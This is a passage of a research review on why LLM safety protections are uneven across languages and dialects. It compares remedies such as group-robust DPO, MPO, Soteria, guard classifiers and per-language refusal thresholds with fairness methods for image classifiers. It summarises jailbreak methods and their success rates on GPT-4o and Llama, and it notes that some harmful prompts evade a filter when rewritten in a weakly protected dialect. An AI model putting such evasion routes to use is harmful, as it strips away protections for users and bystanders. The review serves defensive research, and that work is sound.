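Every change that an image attacker can make with a budget of 8 steps is also possible with 16, so the larger budget is at least as dangerous for every class. Jailbreaks have no such order, because the stronger of two attacks in one language can be the weaker in another. Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o with one attack that rewrites a request as a logical formula and another that forbids the usual wording of a refusal and adds a string of odd text. The logical attack was stronger in English, succeeding for 61 per cent of HarmBench requests compared with 15 per cent for the other, but weaker in Bengali, at 63 per cent compared with 82.

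Several remedies developed for image classifiers don't carry over to training on prompts. Fair Robust Learning (FRL) can enlarge a weak class's budget, the limit on how much an attack may change an image, and CFA shrinks it. A prompt attack has no such budget, so training weak languages against a "stronger" attack has no fixed meaning. FAIR-TAT and TRIX choose which wrong class an attack aims at, but a jailbroken chatbot isn't mistaking one class for another.

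Attacks on a model's activations have a numerical budget, which a developer could set separately for each language. But the same budget would allow a relatively larger change in some languages than in others. In the Llama model that Ifebi and colleagues examined, a change of 1 unit along the main refusal direction would exceed the average distance between harmful and harmless requests outside English, but would cover only about a third of that distance in English. Nobody knows whether weak languages would gain more from a larger budget or a smaller one, and even for images, FRL and CFA take opposite approaches.

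### Errors that are harder to count

If a developer gives extra weight to harmful requests in Swahili and includes no harmless ones, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything in Swahili. Image classification has an automatic check against such shortcuts that refusal training lacks, because calling a dog a cat counts as an error on dogs. A version of FRL for refusals would need separate limits on unsafe answers and false refusals in each language, much as the original limits standard and boundary error. It would also need a judge that is about equally accurate in every language.

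The quality of training data may matter more than the quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Paul and colleagues in which 40,000 filtered Hindi examples aligned a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. This result is encouraging for Hindi, but good data are hardest to get in languages with poor machine translation.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training is the image remedy with the most direct equivalent. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built it on DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers. (Their method shares the initials GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated and widely used form of reinforcement learning.) For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, let

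h = log[π(y₁ | x) ÷ π₀(y₁ | x)] − log[π(y₂ | x) ÷ π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before this training began. If h is positive, the training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO minimises the average of −log σ(βh), where σ turns a number into a probability and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to h. The group version is

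min over π of max over α of Σ α_g × E_g[−log σ(βh)]

E_g is the average over the data for group g, and the weights α_g add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the model learns to do as well as possible for that group. In practice, the weights change gradually, by the same kind of exponential rule WAT uses for image classes. An adjustment for group size keeps the method from neglecting groups with few examples.

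Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on Gemma 2B, using survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most common one in a country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Compared with the ordinary version, group training improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-off country and made the losses more even by raising the weights of two countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. In that case, giving more weight to small groups would have missed the problem, because Egypt and Japan had 570 and 712 questions, while India and China had fewer than 400 each.

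The researchers say that their method has little advantage when groups are the same size and equally hard to learn. That limit matters less for refusals, which are clearly harder to learn in some languages than in others. A greater obstacle is that the researchers tested a task in which the prompt stated the country and the model learned to give each country its own answer, whereas a refusal should usually be the same for everyone.

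The loss is also a poor guide to safety. When training begins, π and π₀ are equal, so h is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every group, however unsafe the model is for some of them. If training raised h equally for English and Swahili, the two groups' weights would stay equal even if the model had started far less safe in Swahili. The method should therefore be better at preventing training from adding a gap than at closing one that already exists.

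Jian and Yang (2026) give another reason for caution in *TPO*. They combined group weights with two other parts, one of which alters the numbers that represent a prompt to raise the loss, as in adversarial training. The table shows Qwen 2.5 0.5B's accuracy, in per cent, at telling preferred answers from rejected ones for the worst group.

| Test data | DPO | Group weights only | Altered prompts only | All three parts |
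|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 77.8 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Different mix of groups | 76.2 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Reworded prompts | 77.0 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Different preferences | 78.2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| All changes together | 76.4 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

Group weights alone, which amount to the method of Ramesh and colleagues, changed results by about a point at most. Altering the prompts improved them by 3 to 6 points. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, group weights again changed the worst-group result by less than a point. The groups here were clusters of similar texts about emotions, so the result may not hold when the groups are languages. Jian and Yang also prove a bound on how far the trained parameters can be from the best ones. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples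 from that group.

The equations for worst-group training apply to language models almost unchanged, but nobody seems to have published a test of the method on refusals, with groups defined either by language or by whom a request targets. The closest studies, from 2026, deal with emotions, mathematics and stereotypes.

### Training on attacks against other groups

Developers can also add training data on attacks that a model resists poorly. Brito and colleagues, whose MiJaBench audit found large gaps in protection between minority groups, tried this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They used DPO to train it to prefer refusals by Gemini, the safest model in the audit, over its own hateful answers.

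In one experiment, the training data excluded every prompt about Native Americans, and the model was then tested on those roughly 2,000 prompts. Its defence rate on them rose from 0.32 to 0.73. A separate run excluded prompts that present prejudice as an exercise in logic, the strategy this model resisted least. The defence rate on those rose from 0.06 to 0.39, so the model still gave harmful answers to 61 per cent of them.

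Language models have one advantage over image classifiers. A refusal is the same answer whichever group a request attacks, so what the model learns about one group can help another. No remedy for image classifiers could protect a class missing from the training data, because the classifier would not have that class among its possible answers.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recognising hatred. The prompts for every group used the same strategies and settings, so the model may have learned to recognise their style. Brito and colleagues did not test for false refusals or measure general ability. A follow-up could check for false refusals with the harmless prompts in ToxiGen. The result also covers only one omitted group, so it doesn't show whether protection became more even across all groups.

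### Using English as the target

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, used a model's strong refusals in English to improve its weak ones elsewhere. They measured the preference for a safe answer over an unsafe one with a reward gap:

RG = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Each token of the safe answer was thus typically about 4.9 times as likely as a token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as likely in Swahili. Unlike h, this measure shows how safe the model already is. MPO trains the model to minimise

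(β × RG in the other language − RG in English)²

MPO computes the English gap from the model before training, separately for each prompt, and another term discourages changes to the English activations. With β at 1, the shortfall is 1.53 for Swahili and 0.98 for Arabic, which has a gap of 0.60. The correction is proportional to the shortfall, so it is about 1.6 times as strong for Swahili as for Arabic. FRL raises a class's weight in a similar way, but it compares the class with an average rather than with the best-protected group.

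Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages and trained on all 700. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail attacks that then succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. ORPO is a variant of preference training that needs no reference copy of the model.

| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
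| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

DPO more than halved the average attack success rate but barely lowered it in Swahili. MPO lowered the rate in every language, and the highest was now 12.4 per cent, in Bengali. The gap between the best and worst languages fell from 38 percentage points to 11. In Gemma 2 9B, MPO helped less in the worst language, lowering the rate in Bengali from 20.3 to 16.5 per cent. The scoring counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks, so some of the gains may come from replies becoming more relevant.

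The results depended heavily on using English as the target. With the Arabic reward gap as the target instead, the average for Llama was 17.0 per cent. With the Bengali gap it was 58.2 per cent, much worse than with no added training. MPO therefore needs one language in which the model already refuses well, and it can't add protections that are missing in that language. If a model doesn't treat a toxic local product as dangerous when asked in English, MPO has no useful English preference to copy into Hausa.

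MPO's results also varied less than those of the other methods when Zhao and colleagues used weaker translation programs. But MPO still needs translated data. Lemofouet and colleagues wrongly suggest in their review that it avoids the need for preference pairs in each language.

It is less clear how many languages the training data must cover. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports DPO training on two Llama models whose refusals had been removed. Each of four training mixtures covered all twelve languages in the study, six high-resource languages, only English, or every language except English. All four mixtures reduced the average failure rate in low-resource languages, from 59.0 per cent to 6.0 or less in one model and from 68.7 to 9.1 or less in the other.

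That looks much better than the DPO result for Swahili, but the models had refused before the removal, so training may have restored an ability instead of teaching a new one. The English-only mixture had 2,889 examples and the full mixture had twelve times as many, so a difference in their results could come from either the languages or the amount of data. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training on high-resource languages alone did consistently worse than a method that targets the parts of a network that several languages share for safety.

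### Changing the network for each language

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, changed only about 3 per cent of a model's parameters. For each language, they looked for the attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) that mattered most in simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They then trained a copy of the model to give harmful answers and adjusted the original in the opposite direction:

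new parameters = original − λ × (harmful copy − original)

They applied this only to the output of the chosen heads, with λ setting the size of the change. They reported that attack success on MultiJail fell by 40 to 60 per cent in high-resource languages but by only 15 to 30 per cent in low-resource ones. Language-specific treatment therefore doesn't guarantee more even protection.

They also made a version with one set of heads for all twelve languages, but its detailed results are mixed. In Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, the average failure rate fell from 39 to 23 per cent for Llama 3.1 but only from 22 to 19 per cent for Phi 3.5. On a second benchmark, the change made Phi 3.5 less safe in five languages, none of them high-resource, and its failure rate in Thai rose from 5 to 16 per cent. The starting rates are also puzzling because, according to the text, they often exceeded 60 per cent in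 low-resource languages on MultiJail, but the highest in the detailed results is 52 per cent.

Soteria needs task data in every language it is used on, which Banerjee and colleagues list as a limitation. Lemofouet and colleagues describe two alternatives that need no retraining. Liang and colleagues edited a small set of safety-related weights, and Shin and Hwang copied safety-related layers from a well-aligned model into one specialised in a low-resource language. Both methods made models safer with little loss of general ability.

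Developers can also steer a model by pushing its activations along a refusal direction from another language, but it is hard to predict whether this will work. Ivanova found that the similarity between two languages' directions poorly predicted whether one would work in the other. Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages need a stronger push, so using the same strength for every language would be too weak for some or needlessly strong for others.

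Like the image remedies, these edits aim to put more effort where protection is weak. Their techniques are new, and so is their main assumption, that a model already refuses well in one language and that this behaviour can be transferred to another. Image classifiers offer no equivalent, because no image class has a finished defence that a developer could copy to a weakly protected class such as cats.

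### What the training does to false refusals

Zhao and colleagues checked that MPO preserved general knowledge, mathematics and conversation, and Banerjee and colleagues checked knowledge and truthfulness. Neither set of tests shows whether a model began to refuse harmless questions in Swahili or Tamil.

Newer work suggests that safety training in many languages can reduce false refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports on training with safety examples built from templates. The test prompts were harmless but closely resembled harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that two open models refused on safety grounds, before and after the training. Three of the languages in the table were left out of the training.

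| Language | Apertus, before | Apertus, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Bengali | 5.2 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Armenian (left out) | 16.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Basque (left out) | 22.1 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian (left out) | 17.3 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The training also made false refusal rates more even across languages, since the languages with the highest rates improved most. But a model that never refused would have a false refusal rate of zero in every language, so these results are an improvement only if the model still refuses the harmful versions of the prompts. If the test prompts resemble the training templates, they may also be easier than the questions people ask in practice. The method in *Who Bridges Safety?* kept the refusal rate on harmless prompts close to the original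 model's.

Ambiguous refusals in the training data can make models easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which open models learned to refuse by imitating OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points because the models learned from unclear refusals in borderline cases. Giving more weight to a language with many such examples could make the problem worse.

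### Guard classifiers and translation into English

Many remedies for image models require retraining the network, but developers can add a multilingual guard classifier to a chatbot without changing its model. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several such classifiers. CultureGuard, trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages and checked by native speakers, did better on non-English tests than classifiers trained on translated English data. SEALGuard raised the defence rate by 48 per cent over Llama Guard in a test covering Southeast Asian languages. ConsistentGuard outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples.

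These results support adding better data for poorly protected groups, one of the simplest ideas behind the image remedies. But developers would also need to count the harmless prompts that a classifier blocks in each language. They would need to repeat the test for each version, because the best and worst languages can change with the design, as Atil and colleagues found.

Developers can also translate prompts into English and use an English classifier. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Bell and colleagues found that this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. That is plausible, since English classifiers have far more training data. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that translation can distort the classification. A mistranslation can remove the harm before the prompt reaches the classifier, and an English classifier may not have learned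 that a local product is toxic. Ge and colleagues have developed a translation method designed to preserve toxicity and demonstrated it on Singlish.

A developer might check both the original prompt and its translation, and block the prompt if either classifier flags it. Suppose each classifier catches 80 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would catch 96 per cent of harmful prompts but block almost 10 per cent of harmless ones. English prompts need no translation, so English speakers would still have only 5 per cent of their harmless prompts blocked, about half the rate for everyone else.

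### A separate threshold for each group

In the two-Gaussian example, both classes had to share one cut-off, and the fairest choice depended on which errors the developer wanted to equalise. An image classifier also can't use one cut-off for cats and another for dogs, because it would have to identify the animal first. A chatbot can usually identify the language of a prompt before deciding whether to refuse, so developers could set a separate cut-off for each language.

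Steering can have the same effect as a lower threshold. Pushing the activations h(x) by λ along the refusal direction v changes the score to

(h(x) + λv) · v = h(x) · v + λ

A push of 4 therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 4. In the earlier invented example, that would protect language B but cause false refusals in language A. Real networks process the activations further, so the two effects are only approximately the same.

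Aziz and colleagues often needed only one or two labelled examples of each kind to improve a cut-off, so this remedy requires little labelling where a model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But a developer can't tell from so few examples whether the false refusal rate is 1 per cent or 10, and would need many more before relying on the new cut-off.

The dialect results for NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter that Kim, Choi and Kim tested, show when separate thresholds would work. A developer could set the threshold for each dialect so that the filter blocks 15.6 per cent of harmless prompts, the rate for standard American English. The published rates allow an estimate of the result if the filter's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for harmful and harmless prompts.

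| Variety of English | Harmless blocked, shared threshold | Harmful caught, shared threshold | Harmful caught, separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 73 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 44 |

For African American English, a separate threshold would nearly remove both differences from standard English. For Chicano English, a separate threshold would equalise false alarms only by letting through more than half of the harmful prompts, because the filter is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in that dialect. An attacker could then get more harmful prompts past the filter by rewriting them in Chicano English. Before setting a separate threshold for that dialect, the developer would have to make the filter better at recognising harm in it.
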